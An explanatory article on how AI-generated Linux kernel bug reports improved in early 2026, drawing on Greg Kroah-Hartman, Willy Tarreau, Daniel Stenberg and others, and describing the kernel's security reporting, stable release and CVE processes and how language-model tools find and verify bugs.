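# Greg Kroah-Hartman's March 2026 account of AI-generated Linux kernel bug reports becoming useful

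## How bugs in the Linux kernel are reported, fixed and numbered

In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, told the news site The Register that bug and security reports made with AI had changed from obviously wrong to real within about a month. He also said that about two-thirds of the patches an AI had written for him were right. The weight these statements deserve depends on how the kernel's developers handled bugs before, and on what Kroah-Hartman can see in his role.

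### The kernel and Kroah-Hartman's part in it

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs and users separate from one another, so a bug in it can break protections that the software running on it relies on. Linux runs in phones and most of the world's servers. Kroah-Hartman told a podcast of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that it also runs in satellites and cow-milking machines. He put its source code at 40 million lines, of which any one machine runs a small part: 1.5 to 2 million on a server, 2 to perhaps 3 million on a laptop, and 5.5 to 6 million on a phone. Much of the rest is drivers, the code for particular pieces of hardware, and a machine without that hardware never runs them.

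Nobody knows all of this code. Each part has one or more maintainers, developers who are responsible for it and decide which changes to accept. Developers send them each change as a patch, a proposed alteration to the source code with a written explanation. Kroah-Hartman's slides for a 2026 talk, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, report that 5,221 developers from more than 375 employers took part in 2025 and that the maintainers accepted 78,209 changes, or 8.9 an hour around the clock. A new version of the kernel came out every eight to nine weeks, and the project gave out about 100 CVEs a week. A CVE is a public identification number for one known vulnerability, and having one does not by itself mean that the flaw is serious.

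Kroah-Hartman has worked on the kernel for about 25 years, starting with a driver he wrote over a weekend, and is now a fellow of the Linux Foundation. As stable maintainer, he looks after the stable releases, which are kernel versions that receive only fixes after publication. In September 2026 he released version 7.1.13, declared the 7.1 series finished and told its users to move to 7.2, according to a post he shared as Greg K-H. He has also been on the kernel's security team since it was created in 2005, and is one of the people who assign the kernel's CVEs.

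He therefore sees suspected vulnerabilities when they are reported privately, and their fixes when they go out to users. Few people are better placed to notice a change in the quality of reports. His account is still one person's impression, and his slides open with a disclaimer that they contain only his personal opinion.

### How bugs come to light

People report many bugs after a machine crashes or a device stops working. Developers also search for bugs with tools, and two kinds of tool were in heavy use long before language models.

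A fuzzer is a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Kroah-Hartman recalled in the podcast that when fuzzers were first used on the kernel, they found thousands of bugs. Google, which ran such tools, paid people to sort through the results and fix the most severe bugs first. About 400 bugs from public fuzzing were still open when he spoke. They are small and hard to trigger, and he likes to leave them to interns.

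Static analysis means searching source code for faults without running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Testing Guide* covers several such tools, including Smatch, which has checks for memory leaks and for numbers that grow too large for the space reserved for them. The guide also warns of false positives, which are reported faults that aren't real, so somebody has to examine each finding before trying to fix it.

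A language model is an AI system, trained on text and code, that can read source code, describe faults in it and write patches. Kroah-Hartman regards bug-finding with such models as another layer of static analysis, though outsiders can set it up more easily than a fuzzer. That ease also leads to bad reports. Maintainers call AI output "AI slop" when it is submitted unchecked and is wrong or worthless, and until early 2026 Kroah-Hartman mostly associated AI reports with slop.

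### From the report to Torvalds's tree

Suppose an administrator, working without AI, notices that an ordinary user of a shared server can crash the machine through a bug in the networking code. The kernel keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, a common mistake called a use-after-free.

The administrator writes a report. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, as it stood at Linux 7.0 in the spring of 2026, requires a report of a security bug to give the affected kernel versions, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs and a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that makes the bug happen. The versions matter because a good part of reports concern bugs that somebody has already fixed. Developers need the reproducer to check whether a fix works, and the rules do not treat a bug that nobody can reproduce as a security bug.

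Next comes the choice of recipients. For most bugs the right place is a public mailing list. A later version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page has the reasoning: a small closed group is likelier to overlook a legitimate use of the code, and it has less equipment to test on, so its fixes tend to be worse. The exception is the security list, the private address security@kernel.org. It exists for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users, and give an attacker a power that he should not have on a correctly configured production system. To describe such a bug in public before anyone has a fix would be to tell attackers where to look. Reporters who are unsure should write privately, so our administrator sends the report to the maintainers of the networking code, whom a script in the source tree will look up, and copies in the security list. (Had an AI found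 the bug, the rules since May 2026 would have required the administrator to treat it as public.)

The people behind that address are a handful of core developers. They serve as individuals and may not tell even their employers what they discuss there before the matter is resolved, according to Kroah-Hartman's overview of the team's work, quoted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* item. They keep the correspondence confidential permanently, but prefer to release a sound fix as soon as one exists. At the request of the reporter or an affected party, they will wait at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, and only so that companies can test the fix and coordinate large rollouts.

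Someone then has to triage the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. Kroah-Hartman describes the security team's role as bringing in the right maintainer. Developers who are brought in often enough are invited to join the team. How serious a bug is depends on the threat model, a statement of which attackers and harms the kernel is meant to withstand. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, users without special permissions must not be able to read one another's private data, alter the kernel's memory or bring the system down. The crash in our example violates the last of these requirements.

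The developers would fix the crash as a regular bug, not a security bug, if only the administrator could cause it, or if it required a deliberately corrupted disk image, physical access to the machine or an experimental driver. They take the same view of attacks that work only in noise-free laboratory conditions, and of ways around one of the kernel's extra defences that don't enable a further attack. Most of what reaches the security team doesn't qualify as a security bug. Kroah-Hartman's examples are reports that the kernel exposes a few bytes of leftover memory, or that a local user can work out addresses the kernel tries to randomise. This matters a good deal for AI reports, because a report can correctly describe a flaw in the code but be wrong about how dangerous it is.

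Ideally, the administrator has also sent a patch. Kroah-Hartman says he would much rather have a broken patch than none, since even a wrong one shows where the bug probably is. A patch's description ends with a few lines in a fixed format, called tags. One gives the author's sign-off, another may credit whoever reported the bug, and a "Fixes" tag identifies the earlier change that introduced it. An "Assisted-by" tag names the AI or other tool used to help make the patch.

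Even when the report was private, the developers usually post the fix on a public list, where they present it as an ordinary bug fix and don't mention security. They post it publicly partly so that it gets tested. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, points out that several groups of maintainers run automatic tests on posted patches and hold a fix back until it passes, and that a fix handed over in private misses these tests. An attacker who reads the lists closely can still work out the vulnerability from the fix, so this arrangement protects people only if they update soon.

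Other developers reply on the list with objections, and the author revises the patch. According to the Linux kernel documentation's page *How the development process works*, the maintainer of the affected area then takes the patch into their own tree, which is a complete copy of the source with its history. From there it goes into the "-next" trees, where developers can see how the changes meant for the upcoming version work together. A maintainer's acceptance does not guarantee that the patch will reach the main kernel.

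That last decision belongs to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and maintains the mainline, the tree from which all releases descend. Each development cycle begins with a merge window of about two weeks, when he accepts close to 1,000 changes a day, according to the Linux kernel documentation. He then closes the window and publishes a series of test versions, during which he accepts mainly fixes, so the fix for our networking bug need not wait for the next cycle. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Torvalds also merged the latest rewrite of the security reporting guide at this stage, in November 2026, shortly before the fifth test version of Linux 7.4.

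### Stable releases and CVE numbers

Few people run Torvalds's mainline tree day to day, so a fix reaches most users when the stable maintainers copy it into versions already released. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* sets conditions that are strict on paper. The patch, or an equivalent, must already be in the mainline. It must be obviously correct and tested, be no longer than 100 lines including context, and fix a real bug that bothers people, although a patch that only adds a new device's identifier is also allowed.

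Developers flag many of these fixes themselves. To find the ones they forget to flag, the stable maintainers have for over a decade used pattern-matching software that compares unflagged patches with known fixes. The researcher Julia Lawall and the kernel developer Sasha Levin developed the software. Kroah-Hartman's slides show 50 changes a day going into the stable trees in 2025, and in the podcast he spoke of 35 bug fixes a day.

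The kernel's CVE team normally assigns a bug its CVE number only once a fix is in a stable release. Kroah-Hartman says this order gives people who follow the stable releases a chance to be safe before the flaw becomes widely known. The security team takes no part in assigning CVEs. A bug reported to the security list can go without a CVE, and a great many bugs with CVEs were never reported there, so a count of CVEs is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities people have reported.

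It is also sensitive to who does the counting. Until February 2024 other organisations numbered the kernel's vulnerabilities, at a rate of about 20 a month. Melotti (2025), in *Linux CVE workgroup*, slides for a developers' conference, put the rate after the kernel project took over at about 60 a week, with more than 1,300 numbers given to past changes besides. The code had not suddenly become worse. (The further rise during 2026, to nearly 2,000 CVEs per release by the headline of Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), is a separate matter.)

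Jones (2024), in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, described how the CVE team chose fixes in its early months. He, Kroah-Hartman and Levin read every patch that entered the stable releases and voted on it. A patch with three votes in favour received a CVE number, and one with two was reviewed again and discussed. They looked for fixes to problems such as crashes, corrupted or leaked data, and use of memory after it had been freed. A fix to a driver for an indicator light would not count. The procedure may have changed since, because *Linux CVE assignment process*, a later post on Kroah-Hartman's blog, Linux Kernel Monkey Log, mentions fixes that are "currently automatically assigned" to CVEs.

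Kroah-Hartman says in the podcast that about a third of stable fixes are given a CVE number, or some 10 to 13 a day. The slides show a similar proportion, with 100 CVEs a week for roughly 350 changes. Jones had reported only 5 per cent, or 863 CVEs for 16,514 changes, but he divided by all changes to the kernel between two versions, including new features.

A third is a high share, and the team intends it to be. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page describes the team's members as "overly cautious", because almost any bug in the kernel might be exploitable and the developer who fixes it often cannot tell whether it is. A bug should be an urgent threat to many people to be handled privately, but it can get a CVE if it could conceivably affect security. Kroah-Hartman says Microsoft and Apple publish only their severe vulnerabilities, which makes it pointless to rank them against Linux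 by the number of vulnerabilities alone.

Kroah-Hartman could shorten the list if he knew which bugs were dangerous, but he insists that he cannot know this for any given user. When asked in the podcast which security myth he would like to be rid of, he chose the belief that he can know it. The same bug may be in code that a thermostat never runs but that a cloud server exposes to thousands of strangers. Jones adds that a bug that is harmless alone can be one step in a longer attack. Severity scores from outside have not helped. Kroah-Hartman says that for a year the US National Vulnerability Database gave all kernel CVEs a score of 5.5, just under the level at which some automatic tools require an upgrade.

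He therefore advises users to take every stable release whole, test it on their own machines and install it, without trying to pick out the fixes that matter. But Melotti, who works at Google, notes that a cloud provider cannot simply restart its machines, so it has to decide for each CVE whether to ignore it, copy the fix into an older kernel or patch the kernel while it runs.

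## What Kroah-Hartman said, and what other maintainers saw

Kroah-Hartman had complained publicly about AI bug reports in at least two posts before the March 2026 interview, though he made a concession in the second.

### Two complaints from 2025

Kroah-Hartman posted a mock version of the factory sign that counts the days since the last accident on the kernel developers' social network. His counted the days since an "AI found security bug" had turned out to be false, and stood at zero. The tool behind the latest report had failed to parse C, the language of most kernel code, and reported a fault that wasn't there. He was seeing several such reports a week for Linux. He wondered why people expected a language model to do better than a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and why they didn't even test the changes they proposed.

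The post shows no date, but the timestamp in its identifier decodes to 15 July 2025. One reply links to a slide that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, had posted on Mastodon. The identifier of Stenberg's post decodes to the same day.

Readers offered explanations for the reports. One thought that many reporters sincerely believe the tools are all-powerful and see themselves as messengers, so they never think to check the results. Another suspected that people wanted a kernel contribution on their résumés. Kroah-Hartman replied that there were easier ways to get one, and that the kernel's staging area, which holds drivers that still need cleaning up, had accepted more than ten patches from newcomers the day before. He also said that kernel CVEs were too common to bring anyone fame, and that anyone who fixed a real bug could get one.

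The sign was back at zero in the autumn, after someone sent the kernel's security team a report that an AI had hallucinated. gregkh now counted about one of these a week, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects. He added that somebody had recently found a security bug with an AI tool, checked that it was real before writing to the team, and sent a patch. The post's identifier decodes to 21 November 2025, and the Linux news site LWN reprinted the opening in *Quote of the week* (2025).

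The drop from several a week to one may be smaller than it looks, because he was talking about Linux in general in July and about reports to the security team in November.

### The interviews in Amsterdam

Kroah-Hartman spoke to Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols of The Register around a press lunch at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, a cloud software conference held in Amsterdam from 23 to 26 March 2026. The Register published the interview on 26 March. In its central passage, reprinted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Kroah-Hartman recalls that "months ago" the kernel was getting AI slop, which he found rather funny and not very worrying. Then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." He says the reports are now good and real, and that all open source projects are getting them.

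Kroah-Hartman was speaking for other projects because their security teams talk to one another often and informally, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026). He said they were all seeing the same shift, and he supposed that the tools had passed some inflection point. He also described 60 patches that an AI had written for him, but said that kernel developers were mostly using AI to review code.

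A month before the conference was late February 2026. That is the date to test against other people's accounts.

His keynote at the conference was about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of products that contain software. *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026* (2026), the list of recordings from CNCF, the organiser, gives its title as "The CRA and What it Means for Open Source Communities". His remarks about AI come from interviews, of which he gave at least two. The second was with theCUBE, a video programme, where he appeared beside Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the maintainers of other core infrastructure projects were all getting real AI-generated reports too, because the tools had become good enough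 to find the bugs. Robinson was more concerned with volume, since people were finding bugs in minutes or hours and sending them straight to the projects.

### The podcast and the later talks

Kroah-Hartman told the story again on the OpenSSF podcast, which Robinson hosts. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* page lists the episode under 30 June 2026, but that must be the publication date. In the recording, he says the change happened "about a month or two ago", then says about two months ago. Counting back from the end of June would put the change in late April or May, well after he had described it to The Register. If the change came in late February, he recorded the episode between late March and late April.

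Another of his remarks is consistent with an early recording. He mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said "not so long ago" that it had found 500 bugs. According to LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026), he probably meant Anthropic's February report on vulnerabilities in open source software.

On the podcast, Kroah-Hartman said the new reports were nicely written and described an actual bug, and that some came with a patch. He said GitHub, curl and HAProxy (a program that distributes network traffic among servers) had also been affected. He told OpenSSF that the kernel could cope because it could distribute reports among its many maintainers, but that he was worried about smaller projects. He did not know what had triggered the change.

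In June he gave a longer time span. In the abstract of his 25 June keynote in London, *AI and the Linux Kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he wrote that AI-created bug reports had been inundating the kernel "over the past six months", which puts the start around the turn of the year. This need not contradict what he said in March, since the abstract is about the number of reports and the interview was about their accuracy. In his slides for the keynote, he still called the security reports real.

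Kroah-Hartman did not mean that every report was correct. In his slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a talk he gave on 11 August according to Samuel (2026), a page headed "The bots lie" puts the error rate of even the best models at a quarter. Samuel, a French reader whose notes on the talk are titled *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, took from it a figure of between a quarter and a third. He also took from it that telling real bugs from false ones requires great skill in the particular code.

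Kroah-Hartman used "real" to mean only that the code contains a bug, not that every such bug was a security bug. *LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), written for a July conference of networking developers, whose code was hit hardest by the surge of reports, puts quotation marks around "security" when it refers to "security" bug reports.

### Tarreau's count of the security list

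The best figures come from Willy Tarreau, who created HAProxy. He has also long been one of the kernel's stable maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. In a comment at LWN, which Willison reprinted, Tarreau described the traffic on the kernel's security list:

- perhaps two years earlier, two or three reports a week;
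- over the last year, probably ten a week, with nothing but AI slop making up the difference;
- since the beginning of 2026, five to ten a day, with Tuesdays and Fridays the worst.

He wrote that most of the reports were now correct, and that the team had needed to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. The team had also begun to receive daily duplicates, in which two people reported the same bug, which had never happened before.

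Tarreau wrote this no later than 31 March 2026, the date of a reader's reply, rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*. The reply also quotes him on how long the flood of reports might last. He suspected, and hoped, that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, in which case the list would eventually clear its old backlog.

Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, or 25 to 50 if nobody writes at weekends. Even at 25 a week, and with "most" meaning barely more than half, the list was getting about a dozen correct reports a week. Two years earlier it had received two or three reports a week in total, correct or not. On this cautious reading, correct reports had increased at least fourfold, and probably much more. These figures are estimates from memory, hedged with "maybe" and "probably", but the increase is too large for rough counting to explain.

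Tarreau's numbers for 2025 are harder to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's. If the list went from two or three reports a week to ten, and the whole increase was slop, it was getting seven or eight slop reports a week. Kroah-Hartman counted one hallucinated report a week in November.

Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau may have been counting different things. A hallucinated report describes a bug that doesn't exist, but "slop" is a broader term, and Tarreau could have included reports of bugs that were already fixed or harmless bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Kroah-Hartman also gave the rate "right now", in one month, while Tarreau was averaging over a year. Kroah-Hartman's July figure of several false reports a week is closer to Tarreau's. Outsiders can't check what either of them counted because the team's correspondence is confidential.

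The difference affects how one reads the March statement. By Tarreau's figures, about three-quarters of the list's reports in 2025 were slop, but most were correct by the end of March 2026. If only one report in ten was false in late 2025, there was much less slop to eliminate, and the main change in 2026 was an increase in good reports. Both men agree that good reports increased.

Tarreau is not a fully independent witness, because he and Kroah-Hartman read the same mailbox. His comment confirms what was happening on the kernel's list, but it can't show that other projects saw the same thing.

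### curl, systemd and a sceptic

Stenberg's account is useful because he had been among the loudest critics of AI reports. His slides for a talk on 1 February 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), still set "AI slop security reports" against "awesome AI tool finding bugs", under the heading that AI gives us the worst and the best simultaneously. At the end of March he replied to Kroah-Hartman that curl, too, was getting many accurate finds. A few days later, in a remark that Willison reprinted on 3 April, he said the slop tsunami had turned into a plain security report tsunami, which was taking up hours of his day.

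On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Almost all of them showed signs of AI, but slop was no longer a problem. Between 15 and 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the rate in 2024, before AI reports became common. The share that described other real bugs was much larger than before.

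About five in six reports to curl were still not vulnerabilities, even in what Stenberg calls the high-quality era. The share of reports that identified vulnerabilities had recovered from the slop period, but had not risen far above its level when humans wrote the reports. The situation was new because curl was now receiving several times as many reports.

Curl's case has a complication that the kernel's does not, because the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February and moved in March from GitHub back to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports. Stenberg dates the change in quality from that return. Some of the slop may have stopped because it could no longer earn money, and curl's figures can't separate this effect from an improvement in the tools. Ending the bounty doesn't explain why good reports multiplied, though.

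Other maintainers saw the same trend. Stenberg ran a poll on Mastodon, which he called quick and unscientific, and listed 28 projects that had seen it, including curl, the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Python, Django and Wireshark. The Swedish trade site etn.se reported in *New problem* that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed him up when he made a similar statement on LinkedIn. The list supports Kroah-Hartman's claim that the kernel was not a special case. But people who had noticed nothing had little reason to answer the poll, and the list leans towards well-known software that many people would think of scanning. No one has checked whether the trend holds for "all open source projects", as he claimed it does.

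Luca Boccassi, who works on systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on many Linux machines, replied in the same thread as Stenberg. He agreed that the quality had improved and dated the change to late 2025. But he complained that language models do not understand complicated security models, so they often report ordinary bugs as security issues.

Hanno Böck, a security researcher who posts as hanno (2026), started the thread by admitting that he tends to favour news about AI failing. He had heard of the first valid reports early in 2026. They were single cases from companies that were evidently building tools to find bugs, and they came with demonstrations of the bug and sometimes with patches. They did not impress him much. When Anthropic found bugs in Firefox, he thought that he too could find plenty of them with unlimited money and a team of top security people. He changed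 his mind because the reports then grew in number, "*very* recently", and came from all directions. He was running out of reasons to doubt that the tools had become good at finding bugs.

He answered Boccassi's complaint by saying that people have the same trouble. Spotting a bug is often easier than deciding whether it is a security bug, which is partly a value judgement.

LWN argued that AI companies have an obvious interest in praising their models, but the maintainers reporting the change probably have no financial reason to do so. This is slightly less clear for Kroah-Hartman, because his employer, the Linux Foundation, is a partner in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and other companies give open source developers money and access to new models. The partners announced the project on 7 April, less than two weeks after the interview appeared. Stenberg, however, had been complaining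 about AI reports for a year, and Böck would have preferred the opposite conclusion.

### When the change came

The witnesses agree on the direction and disagree about the date.

| Witness | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Boccassi, systemd | Quality of AI reports rose steeply | Late 2025 |
| Böck, several projects | First valid reports, as single cases | Early 2026 |
| Tarreau, kernel security list | Five to ten reports a day | Since the start of 2026 |
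| Kroah-Hartman, kernel | Reports went from slop to real | About late February 2026 |
| Stenberg, curl | Slop gave way to many good reports | "Maybe at some point in March 2026" |
| Böck, several projects | Valid reports became numerous | Shortly before 26 March 2026 |

Stenberg gave the last date for curl in a later post, *ignore the slop*, and the posts around it. He wrote them around the middle of the year, when curl was already getting more than one report a day, and he was no longer sure of the month.

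The dates people gave differ partly because they were describing different events, which can be months apart. These were the first good report, a rise in the number of reports, and the point when good reports outnumbered bad ones. Kroah-Hartman was describing the last. He knew of a verified bug found by AI in November 2025, but didn't think then that this shift had happened.

A steady increase in good reports can also look like a sudden change to the person reading them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list gets ten bad reports a week throughout, while the number of good ones doubles every month, from two a week in November to four in December, eight in January, 16 in February and 32 in March. Most reports are still bad in January, but most are good in February, and by March the good ones outnumber the bad by about three to one. Someone who sorts these reports would remember February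 as the month when they became good, even though the good ones had been increasing at the same rate since November.

The real figures were probably less smooth than that. Tarreau described a rise from about ten reports a week to at least 25 "since the beginning of the year", which suggests a steep climb in January, some weeks before the date Kroah-Hartman gave. Such a climb also fits what Kroah-Hartman wrote in the abstract for June.

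CVE counts don't settle the question. LWN counted 64 new kernel CVEs in January 2026, 191 in February and 171 in March. The threefold jump in February matches the timing in Kroah-Hartman's account. But the 2025 rate was about 100 a week, so even February was a slow month, and January was unusually quiet. Any effect of better reports would also show up late, because CVEs are assigned after fixes.

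The clearest sign that the change was under way well before February comes from curl. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that three AI-powered tools, from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and had found probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities that received CVEs. That period began in the summer of 2025, about when Kroah-Hartman was posting that AI tools could not parse C. Specialised tools were already finding real bugs in curl while its public inbox was filling with slop. Reports from everybody else became comparably useful only the following spring.

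## How language models find kernel bugs, and why the results improved

In the summer of 2025, some tools built on language models were finding real bugs in curl while others reported bugs that did not exist. Much of the difference came from the steps between a model flagging a possible bug and the bug being reported.

### From suspicion to report

A person or a controlling program usually starts a search by giving the model one file or function and asking it to look for faults. The model compares the code with mistakes that are common in its training material, such as using a number from an outside source without checking it, ignoring the result of a call that can fail, or using memory after releasing it.

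A match is only a suspected bug, because code that looks wrong in isolation may be safe if another function has already made the missing check. The model therefore has to follow the calls around the code to see where a value comes from and where it ends up.

Many false reports come from stopping at this stage, when a model can write a fluent description of a bug whether or not the bug exists. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried this kind of search with the older models GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the results showed some promise but had too many false positives for large-scale use.

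Better setups test the suspicion first. They put the model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs the programs it writes and returns the results. The model writes a small test that should trigger the bug and runs it against the real software. If the software fails as predicted, the report can include the test as a reproducer. If not, the model can revise its idea or drop it. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) call such a check a "task verifier". They found that Anthropic's Claude models do best when they can check their own work with another tool.

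The test has to have a clear result. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, calls his team's system extremely reliable at removing false positives as long as someone has defined what counts as success. Corrupted memory is easy to recognise because checking tools report it when it happens, but they don't report a wrong decision about who may open a file.

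The kernel is also harder to test than a browser. A kernel bug can crash the whole machine, so testers work in virtual machines, which are simulated computers they can restart after a crash. A driver does little without its device, so someone has to simulate the device too or leave the suspected bug untested.

### A touchscreen that gives the wrong length

Kroah-Hartman fixed a typical example in April 2026, in the driver for NEXIO USB touchscreens. The reply from Dmitry Torokhov (2026), who accepted the patch, includes Kroah-Hartman's explanation.

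The touchscreen sends the computer packets of readings. Each packet begins with a seven-byte header that includes the number of readings that follow and how many of them belong to the horizontal axis. The driver checks the readings one at a time, up to those limits, for values high enough to count as a touch.

The kernel reserves 1,024 bytes for the packet, which leaves room for 1,017 readings after the header. But the numbers in the header can go up to 65,535. The driver subtracted a small amount, which still allowed values up to about 65,279, and never checked the result against 1,017.

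This mistake would never show up with a working touchscreen. But a faulty or malicious one could report sending far more readings than it had, and the driver would then read some 64,000 bytes of unrelated memory. The driver would treat any byte there with a high enough value as a touch, so traces of the kernel's memory could reach ordinary programs as touch coordinates. The driver could also try to read an address with no memory behind it, which causes a fault.

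The patch limits the total to the available space, and the horizontal count to the total. According to its "Fixes" tag, the change that first added support for these touchscreens introduced the bug.

This bug is simple. To find it by reading the code, one has to notice that the number comes from the device, that nothing limits it before the loop, and that it can be much larger than the buffer. People have made and found the same mistake for years. Alan Stern fixed a missing length check in the kernel's general USB code after a colleague found it with a fuzzer, syzkaller. Hans de Goede noticed another while reading the code that processes USB devices' descriptions of themselves.

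### What fuzzers and static analysis would need

A fuzzer could find the touchscreen bug if somebody built a simulated touchscreen for it to control. It would also need a memory checker, because reading past the end of a buffer often causes no visible failure. The fuzzer could then try enormous numbers of packets with little effort, and any failure it recorded would be one that actually occurred.

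Fuzzers miss bugs in code they don't reach. Google (2024) described using AI to write fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a particular function. One target exposed a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades and that, as far as Google could tell, human-written targets could not have found. Another found a new vulnerability in cJSON, in a function that a human-written target already covered. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a bug, because the same line can behave differently under different settings.

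Static analysis doesn't need a touchscreen and can cover every driver in the source tree, but conventional tools apply rules that somebody has written. To catch this bug, a rule would have to treat numbers in a USB packet as untrusted and raise a warning when one of them controls a loop. The tools miss mistakes that no rule covers, and they raise false alarms when the code checks the number in a way the rule doesn't cover.

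A language model also works from the source code and needs no device, but nobody has to write a rule for each mistake. It can use comments, function names and the history of past fixes. But it may report a bug that doesn't exist, or miss a bug on one run and find it on the next. Simple searches take less preparation than a fuzzer, but a system that tests its findings takes more work to build. Mozilla built its harness on its existing fuzzing infrastructure and still had to adjust it many times with the engineers receiving the bugs.

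Language models and fuzzers find overlapping but different sets of bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, from March 2026, reports that many of the less serious bugs Claude found were of a kind that fuzzers usually find. Claude also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not.

Kroah-Hartman regards the surge of AI reports as a repeat of what happened when people first ran fuzzers on the kernel. He told OpenSSF that the mood then was "the world is on fire", and that the developers then worked through the bugs. They also told the companies behind the fuzzers that they should help people use the tools properly, and Google did.

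The comparison with fuzzers fits the backlog well, because a new method finds bugs the old ones missed and developers eventually work through them. It fits less well when the kernel developers need help, because they could take their complaint about fuzzers to a few companies but have nobody to ask when the reports come from anyone with access to a language model.

### The clanker

On 6 April 2026, Kroah-Hartman posted three patches for his own AI-assisted finds in ksmbd, the kernel's built-in server for sharing files over a network. In the covering message, *[PATCH 0/3] ksmbd* (2026), he wrote that he had been trying "some new fuzzing tools" and had picked this code purely because it was simple to set up and test on virtual machines. He said he had potentially found some minor problems that an untrusted client could cause. The patches had passed his "very limited testing", but he asked the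 maintainers not to trust them at all and to check that he wasn't making it all up.

The three patches carried an Assisted-by tag naming gregkh_clanker_t1000. "Clanker" is a disparaging word for robots and AI, and the T-1000 is a robot in the *Terminator* films. Together the patches added nine lines and removed two.

The repair in *[PATCH 1/3] ksmbd* (2026) resembles the one for the touchscreen. A computer on the network sends the server a name and states the name's length. The server used that length without checking that it fitted inside the request, so leftover memory could slowly leak to the other computer. The patch adds five lines that reject requests in which the length doesn't fit. The maintainer replied on the mailing list about twelve hours after Kroah-Hartman sent the three patches, accepting all of them. By 24 April the name-length bug had a CVE number, recorded in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31612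 kernel* (2026).

Patches for other parts of the kernel soon followed. Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tests New 'Clanker T1000' Fuzzing Tool for Linux Patches* quotes the Linux news site Phoronix, which had seen patches for USB, input devices, Wi-Fi, LEDs, the F2FS file system and the LoongArch family of processors within 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel's 'second-in-command' uses local AI bot to hunt bugs* counted close to two dozen clanker patches in the mainline by late April, including some for sound and graphics. A series of eight patches for USB-C displays came on 13 May. One of them, *[PATCH 2/8] usb* (2026), added two lines to handle a device that sends the wrong count.

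After people spent weeks guessing who or what the clanker was, gregkh posted a photograph showing that it is a Framework Desktop, a small computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ processor. According to Tom's Hardware, the processor and its graphics unit can share up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run fairly large language models without a cloud service. He answered "all of them!" when readers asked which models he was running.

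He had not described the software by then. It is also not known how many of the possible bugs the software flagged he discarded for each patch he sent, and without that figure we can't judge how reliable it is. Even less is public about gkh_clanker_2000, a second name in his tags. Phoronix noted only that it appears less often.

The clanker may not be a fuzzer. Tom's Hardware describes it as one and adds that Kroah-Hartman writes the fixes himself. It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* says only that this "appears" to be the arrangement. Kroah-Hartman's phrase "fuzzing tools" supports both accounts, but some of the patches look as though they came from reading code. In *[PATCH 7/8] usb* (2026), he explains that one function lacks a check that its counterpart in another file has. He adds that in normal use the calling code controls the number in question, so the patch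 is a precaution. A fuzzer working through the normal route would not have triggered a failure.

Kroah-Hartman told OpenSSF that he had given reported security bugs to a local model to patch, and that a few of the resulting patches had been merged into the kernel. The clanker may well find some of the bugs and write some of the fixes.

### Five hundred flaws, and then Firefox

The best-documented searches come from Anthropic and Mozilla. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and said it had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the company's testers put the model in an isolated environment with programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions. People then validated every finding.

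A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) objected that Anthropic had given details of only three of the hundreds of flaws, and that it was unclear whether an attacker could use one of those three. The complaint was reasonable in February, when outsiders had no way to check the total.

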